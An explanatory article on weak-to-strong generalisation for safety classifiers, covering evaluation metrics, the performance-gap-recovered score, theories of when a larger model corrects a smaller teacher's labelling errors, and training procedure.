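# Weak-to-strong generalisation in training safety classifiers

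## Safety classifiers, smaller teachers and the scores to compare

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable under a stated policy. Chatbot companies run one alongside the main model to screen users' messages and the model's replies, and social platforms use them to screen posts. Developers also call them guard models or moderation models. Many current ones are language models with a few hundred million to tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

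In weak-to-strong generalisation, a large model trains on a smaller model's imperfect labels and becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Researchers have observed this in several kinds of task. It is less clear whether it holds for safety classifiers, partly because few experiments have tested it directly and partly because several quite different results can be mistaken for it.

### What goes in and what comes out

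*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on open guard models from the company Astroware AI, lists "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point" as terms that arson requests share with forensic work and fire-science teaching. The question "Which accelerants leave no pour pattern near the ignition point?" uses all three, and it could come from an arsonist or from a fire investigator who needs to know when a missing pattern proves nothing. A classifier that relies on such keywords will block the investigator along with the arsonist.

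HaloGuard takes the user's prompt and returns a verdict (safe or unsafe), the policy category that applies, and a confidence for that category. The application that uses HaloGuard then blocks the prompt, lets it through or sends it to a human reviewer. Other guards return a single number, such as the harm score between 0 and 1 in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), where the operator chooses the threshold above which a text counts as harmful.

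The correct label for the arson prompt depends on the policy as well as the wording. A policy for a fire-investigation course would allow it, while one for a children's homework helper might forbid any question about fires that leave no trace. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter moderation model by repeatedly giving it the same posts with contradictory labels, each correct under the policy that came with it. The method works only with policies explicit enough that independent readers reach nearly the same labels, which rules out much of what real platforms write.

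Classifiers also differ in whether they take the policy as input. Traditionally, a classifier infers the policy's boundary from thousands of examples that developers have labelled under it. The policy text itself is never an input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Newer models take both the policy and the content as input. For example, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the successor to CoPE, receives a policy followed by a piece of content and returns 1 if any of the policy's labels apply and 0 if none do.

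This matters when training one classifier on another's labels, because the labels reflect the policy of the model that produced them. If the test set follows a stricter or looser policy, the new classifier can lose points for accurately reproducing the labels it was trained on.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 120 prompts, and 80 of those are harmful. Four measures describe the result:

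- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 73%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the classifier wrongly flags: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

Plain accuracy would be 94%, which sounds better than it is. A classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90% on the same prompts.

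F1 is the score usually reported, but classifiers with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. On sexual content, Chakrabarti and colleagues measured 100% precision and 43% recall for Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, meaning that all its flags were correct but it missed more than half the violations. On hate speech, Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem, with 59% precision and 96% recall. Operators often cannot accept either pattern, so *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* describes a more practical comparison, which measures each guard's recall at a fixed, small false-positive rate.

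Changing only a classifier's strictness can change its F1 substantially. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with a third label, "controversial", for texts whose status depends on the policy. Strict mode counts these texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Switching the 8B model from strict to loose, with the same weights, raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of chatbot queries, and lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, another safety benchmark. The model's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, which an operator could not know in advance. *FlexGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness on a benchmark built to test for it, where Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by as much as 19.2% between its best and worst strictness settings. A new classifier that only flags less often than its predecessor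 could therefore gain more than ten points on some benchmarks without getting any better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

### Why a smaller model would do the teaching

Here, the smaller model is the teacher and the larger one is the student. The teacher assigns weak labels, which are harm labels or probabilities of harm that nobody has checked for accuracy.

Cost is the most obvious reason for the arrangement. Large platforms face billions of moderation decisions a day, and Chakrabarti and colleagues note that a call to a frontier model often costs cents. Human labels take time and money to gather, and the work exposes reviewers to graphic material. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which works directly from the written policy. A platform therefore has good reason to want many labels but to avoid commissioning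 them from people.

Platforms often already use a small moderation model. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review by a larger reasoning model. A small model in that position has classified a great deal of real traffic under the platform's own policy, and its past decisions are a free training set for the larger model. The larger model would justify its running costs by handling the harder cases that the small one passes along.

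Small moderators can also match or beat larger ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that ShieldGemma 2B, one of Google's guards, scored 62.4% against 54.7% for the 9B version, and that Llama Guard 3 1B scored 59.9% against 48.4% for the 8B version. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark covering many domains, also found that smaller guards do not always score below larger ones. Some of these gaps may come from badly placed thresholds, since a single score does not distinguish poor judgement from excessive caution. But the pattern recurs under other training methods. In *UniGuard* (2026), the 4B and 8B guards performed only marginally better than the 0.6B version.

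That evidence makes a small moderator a more plausible teacher, but it also means the larger model may have little extra ability for the training to bring out.

The usual direction of teaching is the reverse. In distillation, a large model trains a small one so that the small one can do nearly the same job more cheaply. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, distilled the 8B Llama Guard 3 into a model of 435 million parameters, because phones lack the memory for a guard of several billion. Their training objective adds two penalties:

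(1 − λ) × (distance between the student's and the teacher's probabilities) + λ × (student's error on the dataset's own harm labels)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the dataset's labels count. In the simplest weak-to-strong training, λ is zero, so the student learns only from the teacher's output, and the student is larger than the teacher, the reverse of distillation. A distilled student succeeds fully if it copies its teacher perfectly, but a larger student that does the same with a smaller teacher repeats all of the teacher's mistakes and costs more to run.

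Smaller teachers can help larger students in some settings. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested distillation in both directions during pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Smaller teachers made an 8B student worse at predicting text like its training data, but small-to-large distillation helped on unfamiliar text and on later tasks. These results concern language modelling and do not show that the same would happen with moderation.

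### The oversight analogy

Interest in small teachers grew out of a worry that human oversight will not keep up with future AI. Developers steer today's models largely through human ratings of their behaviour, which stops working once a model does things that people cannot evaluate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, starts from this problem and gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater can reliably call safe or dangerous.

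Nobody can yet run an experiment with an AI far beyond human ability, so they proposed a stand-in. A small model plays the part of the human overseers and a large model plays the part of the AI that they cannot fully check. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels for the task. It becomes the teacher.
2. Let the teacher label held-out examples, meaning examples it did not train on.
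3. Train the large model on those labels. It becomes the student.

Burns and colleagues include the labelling in the first step. In their third step, the large model is trained on correct labels. This run is used only for comparison.

The student could end up more accurate than its labels if a large pretrained model already contains most of what the task requires, because the teacher then only has to indicate which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues tested this on general language benchmarks, chess puzzles and reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply people will prefer). Students usually outperformed their teachers, but the margin varied widely between tasks.

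Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the analogy. Future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, so they might reproduce human errors more readily than today's large models reproduce those of small ones. Pretraining text also contains many examples of people doing the tested tasks competently, but no such examples exist for abilities beyond the human level. Both differences could make present results too optimistic a guide to overseeing superhuman AI. They matter less to a platform that only wants a better moderator, which can benefit from the student's competence even if it came from human writing.

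Researchers still use this set-up, although the work described here did not concern moderation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a 4B student from a 0.5B teacher, with separate training data for each model. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had closed 23% after tuning earlier methods for a week. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' most effective method brought no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it at production scale.

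### Four scores and three claims

Judging such an experiment takes four scores, all on the same test set, under the same policy and with the same metric:

- The base score is the larger model's score before any training on the teacher's output, for instance when it receives only the policy and a prompt.
- The teacher score is the smaller model's.
- The student score is the larger model's after training on the weak labels.
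- The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels for the same task.

Burns and colleagues combine three of these into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

With a teacher at 80%, a student at 85% and a ceiling of 90%, PGR is (85 − 80) ÷ (90 − 80) = 0.5. Training on the weak labels has brought the student halfway from the teacher's score to the score it would have reached with correct labels. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that falls below its teacher gets a negative value.

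The base score does not appear in the formula. This is a serious omission for anyone deciding whether to do the training, as some invented cases make plain:

| Situation | Base | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model starts out poor | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Larger model starts out good | 88 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Student improves but stays below its teacher | 70 | 80 | 77 | 90 | −0.3 |
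| Teacher is already close to the ceiling | 70 | 89 | 88 | 90 | −1.0 |

A larger model that drops from 88% to 85% has been made worse by its training, yet it has the same PGR of 0.5 as a model that gained fifteen points. A student that improves from 70% to 77% has beaten its base model, but an operator who already has the 80% teacher would have no reason to deploy it. With a teacher at 89%, a student can come within two points of the ceiling and still be worse than its teacher.

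"Beats its base model", "beats its teacher" and "nears the ceiling" are therefore separate claims. If a student beats its base model, training it was worthwhile compared with writing a prompt. If it beats its teacher, there is a reason to run the larger model instead of the teacher. If it nears the ceiling, that suggests correct labels would have added little. A platform would save the most money if this last claim were true.

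PGR also becomes unstable when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling, which may often be the case in moderation. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9 for its 0.8B model and 92.0 for its 4B model. Nobody has reported training the 4B model on the 0.8B model's labels, but if it scored 91.5 after such training, its PGR would be 0.55 for an improvement of 0.6 points. The ShieldGemma and Llama Guard figures suggest that a larger model can do worse than a smaller one even with correct labels, in which case the gap is negative and PGR is meaningless. Reports should always give the raw scores alongside PGR.

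It can be hard for a trained classifier to beat its base model. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply with scale. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples rivalled full training on many tasks. Moderation shows a similar difficulty, even when the training data did not come from a smaller teacher. Zentropi trained Google's Gemma 4 26B for moderation and raised its average F1 from 0.76 to 0.81, but its F1 on drug-related content fell from 0.81 to 0.76. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard the policy of the social network Bluesky in place of its built-in categories. Llama Guard improved, but on all four groups of posts it remained worse than the general-purpose model from which Meta had made it.

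*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) reports a small experiment in which GPT-2 small taught GPT-2 medium to recognise unsafe prompts. The student scored 0.750, slightly above the teacher's 0.725 and well below the ceiling run's 0.863, for a PGR of 0.18. The paper gives no score for GPT-2 medium before the training, so it doesn't show how much the training improved the model. A 2019 model that follows instructions badly would probably have done poorly from a prompt alone, but that is a guess, and it would be unreliable for a more capable student.

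## When a larger model can correct a smaller model's errors

To become more accurate than its teacher, a student has to disagree with it on some texts and be right in most of those disagreements. Training does not reward this directly, because it penalises a disagreement equally whether the teacher was right or wrong. Any improvement comes from teacher mistakes that are hard for the student to copy.

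### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Suppose a teacher mislabels a random 20% of prompts. Of every 100 prompts asking how to hurt someone, about 80 are labelled "harmful" and 20 "acceptable". Nothing in the wording distinguishes those 20, so the student fits the labels best by giving all such prompts a 0.8 probability of harm. Acceptable prompts likewise get 0.2. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the student classifies every prompt correctly, although its teacher was right only 80% of the time.

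To correct a smaller model's errors, a larger model needs enough examples of each kind of text. With five examples, the majority label is wrong about 6% of the time, and with 25, about 0.04%. The larger model must also learn the general pattern, even though it is able to memorise each prompt with its label instead.

Suppose the teacher misses 60% of self-harm prompts, and nothing in the text distinguishes the ones it misses from the ones it catches. The student learns to give every self-harm prompt a 0.4 probability of harm. At a threshold of 0.5 it misses them all, so recall falls from the teacher's 40% to zero. At a threshold of 0.3 it catches them all, without flagging acceptable prompts as long as those score below 0.3.

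Lowering the threshold can cause the classifier to flag harmless texts. A score of 0.4 means only that the teacher flags 40% of similar texts. If the teacher also wrongly flags 40% of song lyrics about grief, those lyrics score 0.4 too, and no threshold separates them from the self-harm prompts. The operator needs some correctly labelled examples to check whether this is happening.

Real teachers rarely make mistakes at random. A classifier normally returns the same label each time it receives the same text, so something about the text produces the mistake. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives this as a reason why standard theories of noisy labels do not fit weak-to-strong training. Suppose the self-harm teacher catches explicit prompts but misses those written in slang, which make up 60% of the total. A student that recognises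 the slang can fit these labels perfectly by scoring explicit prompts at 1 and slang prompts at 0, and it then misses the same prompts as its teacher.

| Teacher's mistakes on harmful prompts | Teacher's recall | Student's score for harm | Student's recall at 0.5 | Student's recall at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, at random | 80% | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Misses 60%, with no visible pattern | 40% | 0.4 | 0% | 100% |
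| Misses 60%, all of them in slang | 40% | 1 if explicit, 0 if slang | 40% | 40% |

A larger model's extra ability can hurt in the slang case, because a model that recognises slang more reliably can also learn more reliably that the training labels leave it unflagged. Experiments that add random noise to a guard's training labels do not test for this.

### Texts that mean the same thing

The student in the slang example might still correct its teacher. If it learned in pretraining that a slang prompt and an explicit one mean the same thing, it will tend to give them the same label. Copying the teacher's mistake on the slang would then mean mislabelling the explicit prompts too, which the training penalises.

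Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They divide texts into groups that share a true label, and call the teacher's error rate in a group α, which must be below one half. Each text has neighbours, for instance its fluent paraphrases. Two further conditions matter:

- The student must be robust, meaning that it gives most texts the same label as their neighbours.
- The group must have *expansion*, meaning that correctly labelled texts have many neighbours among the mislabelled ones. If a large enough set makes up a share p of the correctly labelled texts, its neighbours must make up more than c × p of the mislabelled ones. A higher c means that the two kinds are more thoroughly mixed.

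If the student also fits the weak labels reasonably well, its true error in the group is at most

disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α ÷ (1 − 2α)] × share of texts where the student is not robust.

Suppose a teacher is wrong on 20% of the texts in a group, and a fully robust student disagrees with it on 20% of the texts in that group. If c = 1, the student's error is at most 20% − 10% = 10%, half the teacher's. If c = 0.5, the limit is 25%, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

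Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier using the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They used machine-written paraphrases as neighbours. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

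| True label | Teacher's error | Estimated c | Student's error where the teacher gave a label | Student's error where it gave none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference from the estimates of c. The test was small, and Lang and colleagues could only approximate c because computing it exactly is intractable.

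The film rule is also a spurious correlation, a cue that often accompanies the right answer without being the reason for it. A student that only counted words could match the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". SentenceBERT's richer representation made that harder, but the student evidently still followed the rule on positive reviews containing "horrible".

A student model could also learn a teacher's keyword errors in moderation. For example, a teacher might flag all 1,000 prompts containing "accelerant", of which 900 come from would-be arsonists and 100 from fire-science students. The rule "flag requests for help with arson" would match 90% of these labels, while "flag the word" would match all of them. To correct the error, the student has to treat fire-science questions alike with and without the word, so that the many harmless questions without it outweigh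 the flagged ones.

The last column of the table is relevant to distribution shift, where a model has to classify texts unlike those it was trained on. The student did much better than guessing on reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled. On positive reviews, it did slightly better on these than on the ones the teacher had labelled wrongly. A platform that trains only on its small model's confident labels would rely on the same effect. But the shift here was mild, since all the reviews came from one site and the task stayed the same. The theorem for unlabelled texts also requires them to have neighbours among the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover a newly coined code word that the student cannot connect to anything familiar.

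The requirement that α stay below one half is easy to overlook, because a classifier can score well overall and still do badly in one category. Llama Guard 3 would fail this requirement as a teacher for sexual content, where its recall was 43%.

### How disagreement can measure improvement

A second body of theory starts from the disagreement left over after training, called the misfit. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions,

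student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

Each model's error is the average squared difference between its scores and the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's. Burns and colleagues had already observed that students that disagreed more with their teachers tended to gain more.

The geometric proof treats the teacher as a point and everything the student could learn as a region that does not contain it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the truth lies inside it, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared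 distance from student to truth.

The worked cases above satisfy the formula exactly. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the teacher's squared error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.16, so the student's error is 0.04. For the self-harm prompts that the teacher misses without a pattern, the teacher's error is 0.60 and the misfit is 0.24, so the student's error is 0.36. The student's squared error is much lower than the teacher's, but its recall falls to zero at a threshold of 0.5. In the slang case, the student matches the teacher exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student's error is the same as the teacher's.

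The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Convexity holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer on fixed features, but generally fails when training changes the whole network. The student must also be able to represent the true function, although one version of the theorem allows a close approximation and adds error terms to account for the difference.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties such as solubility, where the gain closely tracked the misfit. They also derived a rule for choosing among several teachers, which is to train a student on each and keep the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is smallest. On one molecular dataset with eight teachers, the rule picked the best student. The rule still requires some correct labels to measure each teacher's error.

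A student's disagreement with its teacher, called misfit, is a good sign only when the student represents the task better than the teacher does. When Charikar and colleagues gave both networks little pretraining data, the larger student learned worse features than the smaller teacher, and misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same could happen in families of guard models whose larger models score below their smaller ones, so parameter count is a poor guide to which model should teach.

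Safety classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident wrong answers heavily, and the 2024 theorem does not cover it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result, with a change to the training objective. Write t for the teacher's probability of harm and s for the student's. Ordinary training on weak labels amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

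t log(t/s) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − s)),

while their guarantee requires the reversed version

s log(s/t) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − t)).

The reversed formula divides by t and 1 − t, so the teacher has to supply probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no labels. The student must also average the outputs of k separate final layers, because the functions that a single final layer can represent do not form a convex set. The guarantee has an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

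In their tests on four text datasets, they used GPT-2 as the teacher for three larger versions of the model. Every student had a lower loss than the teacher, and the larger students had lower losses and disagreed with the teacher more. However, the reduction in loss was smaller than the misfit, partly because even students trained on correct labels could not fully learn the tasks. Mulgund and Pabbaraju stress that the theorem concerns loss and does not guarantee higher accuracy, the same gap as in the self-harm example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related bound that does not require convexity.

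Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved much the same result in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. In their experiments, the reversed loss outperformed the ordinary one in most settings and was more robust to noisy labels. They also showed that the difference in loss between student and teacher cannot exceed a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces that disagreement, so the closer the student gets to its training objective, the less it can improve on a poor teacher.

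### What pretraining supplies

Both theories assume that the student already has useful features. In a later paper, *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study where these features come from. They use a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part common to many tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. A pretrained student learns the easy part from the teacher's labels and keeps the hard part from pretraining. In moderation, the easy part might be which topics the platform screens for, and the hard part understanding irony or slang. However, they worked with small mathematical models and did not study moderation.

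They also found that a student can outperform its teacher when the teacher was trained with too little regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting the noise in its data. Such a teacher carries that noise into its labels, and a suitably regularised student can remove some of it. If the teacher already had the ideal amount of regularisation or more, a student with the same features and the same type of penalty could never beat it. Training the small model better may therefore achieve part of the student's gain at lower cost.

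Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student whose pretraining has narrowed the right feature down to a small family of candidates. The weak labels identify which candidate the task needs. Awano and Suzuki proved that this takes fewer examples than the teacher needed to learn the task. The teacher's error limits their guarantee, so a less accurate teacher leaves the student with a less exact version of the feature. They confirmed the theory only on synthetic data.

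The largest experiment on pretraining concerns reward modelling. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 154 snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining. Each snapshot was trained as a student on labels from a teacher, a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family, using datasets that compare chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. Students from the earliest snapshots did worse than their teachers. Students from later snapshots did better than their teachers, and scores then levelled off and fluctuated.

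Student success closely tracked the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the snapshot's internal features while the model itself stays fixed. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance (R² ≈ 0.90) and predicted success better than pretraining loss did. This makes a probe an attractive test to run before training. However, the strong correlation is partly expected, because the students were also linear layers on fixed features and differed from the probes mainly in the labels they learned from. The correlation was also measured across snapshots of one model, while a platform has to choose between different models.

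### Models that make different mistakes

A student can also improve when the teacher has knowledge that the student lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, called this complementary knowledge and tested whether it predicts the student's gain. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. None of the tasks involved moderation.

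Before training, they measured how similar each pair's answers were:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The correction for chance matters because accurate models often agree just by both being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. The full measure also accounts for the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

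Teacher-student pairs with less similar answers gained more, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflected the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. With that difference held constant, the correlation fell to −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in gain. Similarity helps predict the gain, but similarity alone would be a weak basis for choosing a pair. Goel and colleagues also note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

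On average the students started at 75.1% accuracy, the teachers scored 79.2%, and the trained students reached 82.5%. The ceiling was 86.3%, so these averages give a PGR of 0.46. Goel and colleagues then looked separately at the questions on which the teacher and the ceiling model disagreed:

- Where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, the students were right 71.9% of the time.
- Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time.

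They attribute the 71.9% to the student's own latent knowledge and the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Both explanations are slightly overstated, because the students may have answered many of the first group correctly before any training, and two models trained on different labels will differ on some questions by chance. Still, the second figure suggests that the score from training on correct labels is not a strict upper limit. A model that correctly answered every question that either the teacher or the ceiling model got right would have scored 89.2%.

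The same work compared 130 language models and found that as models become more accurate, their mistakes become more similar, even between models from different developers. If guard models follow this trend, newer teachers will make fewer mistakes, but the student will share a larger proportion of them.

### Errors of ability and errors about the policy

A larger model's pretraining can help it correct some of a smaller teacher model's errors, but not others. A teacher that flags a gamer's complaint that "this level is killing me" has misclassified a figure of speech. One that passes a threat written in Tagalog may be unable to process the language. These are errors of ability, and a larger model with better language comprehension may correct them.

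Suppose instead that a platform used to allow fasting tips and now bans posts that encourage extreme fasting. A teacher trained under the old rules labels all such posts acceptable, which is an error about the policy. The larger model may understand the posts and know that extreme fasting is dangerous, but it can't learn from its pretraining that this platform has changed its rule.

We can tell the two errors apart by imagining a reader who understands every text but knows the policy only from the teacher's labels. That reader would notice that the gamer's complaint doesn't belong with the real threats, but would also conclude that fasting tips are allowed.

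Both theories predict that policy errors survive training. The teacher is wrong about every post in the group, so its error rate there is far above the limit of one half. The group is also easy to recognise, so the student can represent the old rule exactly. That leaves no misfit between student and teacher, and therefore no predicted gain.

Giving the student the written policy as an input could turn some policy errors into errors of ability, because the student can then read the new rule. But if the weak labels contradict the policy, training may teach the student to ignore it. Labels that follow an outdated rule need correcting or removing before training.

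Pretraining can also cause mistakes where the policy is unusual. A homework helper for children might ban questions that most people would consider harmless. A teacher trained under that policy would flag them correctly, but the larger model's general idea of harm would favour allowing them. Goel and colleagues found something similar in their language tasks. On training questions where the teacher and the ceiling model disagreed, the students were about equally accurate whichever of the two was right. On new questions, the students relied more often on their prior knowledge. Under an unusual policy, that tendency would lead the student to override the teacher's correct labels.

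### Checking a pair before training

An operator can check much of this with a modest set of correctly labelled texts. None of the work above tested the following procedure on moderation models, so it is best used to rule out poor pairs of models.

1. Label a sample under the current policy, with at least 100 harmful texts in each important category and a similar number of acceptable texts on the same subjects.
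2. Measure the teacher's errors separately for each category, and for recognisable groups such as slang or a particular language. Where the teacher is wrong more than half the time, buy correct labels instead of using its own.
3. Sort the teacher's mistakes into errors of ability and errors about the policy, and relabel the training texts affected by the policy errors.
4. Run the larger model on the remaining mistakes, using either a prompt containing the policy or a linear probe trained on other correctly labelled texts. If it gets few of them right, it has little to contribute.
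5. Using only the harmful texts, train a probe on the larger model's features to separate those the teacher caught from those it missed, and score it on texts held back from its training. Do the same for the acceptable texts. A probe that does no better than chance suggests that the mistakes will look random to the student. A successful probe means that the student could learn to copy them.

In a sample of a hundred texts, an observed miss rate of 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a category with a miss rate near the limit of one half needs a larger sample.

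The fourth and fifth steps can conflict. A larger model might recognise that self-harm prompts written in slang are harmful, and also that its teacher misses prompts of this kind. Whether it corrects or copies the teacher's mistake then depends on the training, including how long it runs and how heavily it penalises disagreement with the teacher.

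## Training the larger model on the smaller model's labels

The basic method is ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on examples of one task), except that the labels come from the teacher. Most later work follows the design of OpenAI's 2023 experiments, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated on open models. Neither set of experiments covered moderation.

### The procedure

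1. Split the correctly labelled data. Burns and colleagues cut each dataset in half, trained the teacher on the first half and kept the second for the student. Items that shared a question or premise always went into the same half. In moderation, the groups to keep together would be messages from one conversation, reposts of one text, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules) built on one template.
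2. Have the teacher label only texts that it did not train on. A classifier does unusually well on its own training examples, so its labels for them would contain fewer mistakes than the labels it produces in use.
3. Choose between hard labels, which record only "harmful" or "acceptable", and soft labels, which record the teacher's probability of harm. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for classification and reward modelling.
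4. Fine-tune the student. For classification, Burns and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that scores two classes, then trained on the weak labels for two epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32.
5. Decide when to stop. Without correct labels, developers can only watch how well the student predicts the teacher's labels on a further set of texts. EleutherAI therefore used four separate sets: correct labels to train the teacher, weak labels to train the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop, and correct labels for the final test.

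When harmful texts are rare, accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training, because a student that flags nothing still matches the teacher's labels on almost every text. EleutherAI instead used ROC AUC, which a student cannot raise by flagging nothing. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

Soft labels usually carry more information than hard ones. If a teacher gives a slang threat a 0.4 probability of harm and a cake recipe 0.01, rounding turns both into "acceptable" and discards the difference. But a student that reproduces all of a poor teacher's uncertainty may also learn noise, which is why Yao and colleagues favour the reversed KL loss described earlier. If the student cannot distinguish two texts that the teacher scores at 0.99 and 0.30, the ordinary loss is lowest when the student gives both the average, about 0.65.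 The reversed KL loss is lowest when the student averages the log-odds, which gives 0.87, so the teacher's confident label has more influence.

The reversed loss helps only if the weak model's confident labels are mostly right. Yao and colleagues swapped some of the weak labels in a training set of reward-modelling data about harmlessness. With 30% swapped, a GPT-2 Medium student taught by GPT-2 Base reached 90.0% accuracy with the reversed loss and 81.7% with the ordinary one. With 50% swapped, it reached 45.4% with the reversed loss and 54.0% with the ordinary one. Each figure comes from a single run. A moderation teacher that is confidently wrong about a whole category would pose a similar risk.

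It may also matter whether a classifier labels each token (a word or part of a word) or the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained classifiers to find medical text in pretraining data, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that a developer might want to remove. Token-level classifiers could improve on weak labels, but document-level classifiers could not. Guard models usually give one verdict for a whole text, so the result is discouraging, although finding medical text is a different task from moderation.

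### What OpenAI found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Their 22 text-classification datasets covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, with roughly equal numbers of each answer. For reward modelling, they used the comparisons of replies that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

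On the classification tasks, the typical PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students. In reward modelling it was about 10%, and it almost never exceeded 20% even when teacher and student were close in size. Chess results varied with the size gap between teacher and student, and some students that learned from much smaller teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

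Moderation requires a yes-or-no judgement about a text, as the classification tasks do. But the answer depends on a company's own standards, which makes it more like predicting which reply people will prefer. Burns and colleagues do not explain why results differ between classification and reward modelling, so neither 50% nor 10% is a safe forecast for moderation.

The students also overfitted to the teacher's mistakes, which was unusual because it could happen before they had seen any training example twice. In reward modelling with a wide gap between the models, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch.

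Students also often agreed with their teachers on more test items than the teachers got right, so they must have shared some of their teachers' mistakes. For example, if a teacher is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 85%, they share mistakes on at least 15% of items, which is half of the teacher's mistakes.

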